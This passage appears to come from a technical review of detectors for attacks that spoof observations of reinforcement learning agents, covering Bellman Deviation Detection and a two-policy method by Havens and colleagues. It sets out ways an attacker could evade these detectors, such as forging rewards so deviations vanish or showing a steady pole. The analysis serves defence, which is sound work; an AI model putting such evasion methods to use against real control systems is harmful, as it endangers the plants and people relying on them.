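This worst case can be much harder than a typical one. Suppose there are 33 pairs, as in the simulation, and their drifts are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and the same standard deviation. The smallest drift in magnitude would typically be about 3% of a standard deviation and the largest about 2.3 standard deviations, nearly 90 times as large. A designer who relied on the condition would often reject a detector that works.

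### How long the agent must learn

The attacker's model error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t_b, where t_b is the number of steps spent eavesdropping. The agent's value error also shrinks with the square root of its learning time, t_a. Keeping the advantage therefore requires a learning time proportional to

t_b (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³

If the attacker eavesdrops for ten times as long, the agent must also learn for ten times as long. The factor that depends on γ is about 9 when γ is 0.4, 3,610 when it is 0.9, and 4 million when it is 0.99. The formula leaves out a constant, so these numbers are not direct ratios of learning times, but they do imply that an agent with γ = 0.9 needs about 400 times as much learning as one with γ = 0.4 to stay ahead of the same attacker. The agent has to learn the consequences of its actions far into the future, while the attacker only has to learn what happens at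 the next step.

The penalty may be smaller in some tasks. The derivation treats the size of the values as fixed, but a higher γ can increase the differences in value between states, and the same model error then causes a larger drift.

Rani and Franceschetti also conclude that no detector could do better than this proportional growth. However, their proof assumes the information advantage condition, which comes from their detector, so it doesn't establish a limit for detectors that work differently.

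### A random walk with eleven states

The simulation is a random walk on the positions from −5 to 5. The agent can try to step left, stay or step right. It moves as intended 60% of the time, lands one position to either side of its target 30% of the time, and lands two positions away 10% of the time. The reward is 5 in the centre and falls by 1 with each position away from it, reaching 0 at either end. The discount factor γ is 0.4.

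In the first test, the agent learned from 5,000 steps and the attacker from 1,000. The largest average deviation stayed below the alarm bound without an attack and settled above it under attack. Rani and Franceschetti then varied both learning times and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. A nearly straight line separated the combinations where the agent usually detected the attack from those where it usually missed it, as the formula predicts.

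All the trials used γ = 0.4, so they didn't test the steep penalty for higher values. The published results include detection rates but not false positive rates. The alarm bound requires a limit on the agent's value error, which an experimenter can calculate when the true dynamics are known. A real agent would have to estimate this limit, and Rani and Franceschetti suggest bootstrap methods, which repeat the calculation on resampled data.

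The simulation also suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary. The paper describes the two end positions as absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave them. An attacker who has seen each action even once in those positions can copy the result exactly, so the smallest drift is zero and the condition fails, however accurate the agent's values are. Detection can still succeed because the drift is larger elsewhere.

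A robot with continuous joint readings almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it would have nothing to average. Rani and Franceschetti leave agents that use neural networks to future work. Their guarantee also holds only in the limit of infinitely many visits to each pair, and does not bound how long the alarm may take. They allow reward noise with infinite variance, which makes the theorem more general, but such noise can make the averages converge very slowly.

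### Where the reward comes from

Rani and Franceschetti assume that, during the attack, the agent receives the correct reward for the *false* transition, plus noise. This would fit an agent whose own software calculates the reward from its observations. If the attacker also controlled the reward and knew the agent's learned values, it could make every deviation exactly zero by reporting a reward of Q̂(s, a) − γV̂(s′) at each step.

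True rewards from the real plant, sent over a protected channel, could expose even an attacker with a perfect copy.

Many agents receive no reward after training, because designers often calculate it in a simulator from quantities the real machine can't measure, such as the exact distance to every obstacle. Bellman Deviation Detection can't run without a reward, but detectors that monitor only observations and actions can.

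### Switching policies when the rewards look wrong

*Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) assumes that the attacker can alter the observations but not the reward. The agent learns under intermittent attack. It has one policy for normal operation, another for attacks, and a master policy that chooses between them.

The master policy bases its choice on *advantage* estimates, which measure how much better or worse the outcome was than the agent predicted. In its simplest form, the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), much like the Bellman deviation with the opposite sign. Using two policies also prevents experience gathered under attack from corrupting what the agent has learned about normal operation.

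Havens and colleagues first tested the two policies by giving the master correct information about whether the attack was on. Attacked and normal periods each lasted 200 steps on average. In a later evaluation without attacks, the two-policy agent achieved 99% of the normal return and an ordinary agent achieved 47%. When the earlier periods averaged two steps instead, the figures were 95% and 79%. These results show the benefit of separate policies when detection is perfect, but the experiment didn't test detection.

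Havens and colleagues used a simulated pole balanced on a cart, with 5,000 attacked steps followed by 10,000 normal ones. The master received no information about when the attack was on, and both policies started out random. After some initial learning, the master used different policies in the attacked and normal periods, with few exceptions. They show this in a plot but give no error rates. The attacks were random noise or a bias in the observations, and were not optimised against the agent or the master.

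Havens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to receive an unexpected reward before it can notice the attack. They argue that an attacker would struggle to avoid detection, because the false observations would have to make the agent expect rewards as bad as the ones it actually receives. In the pole-balancing task, however, the reward doesn't change until the pole falls, so an attacker could avoid detection until then by showing the agent a steady, upright pole.
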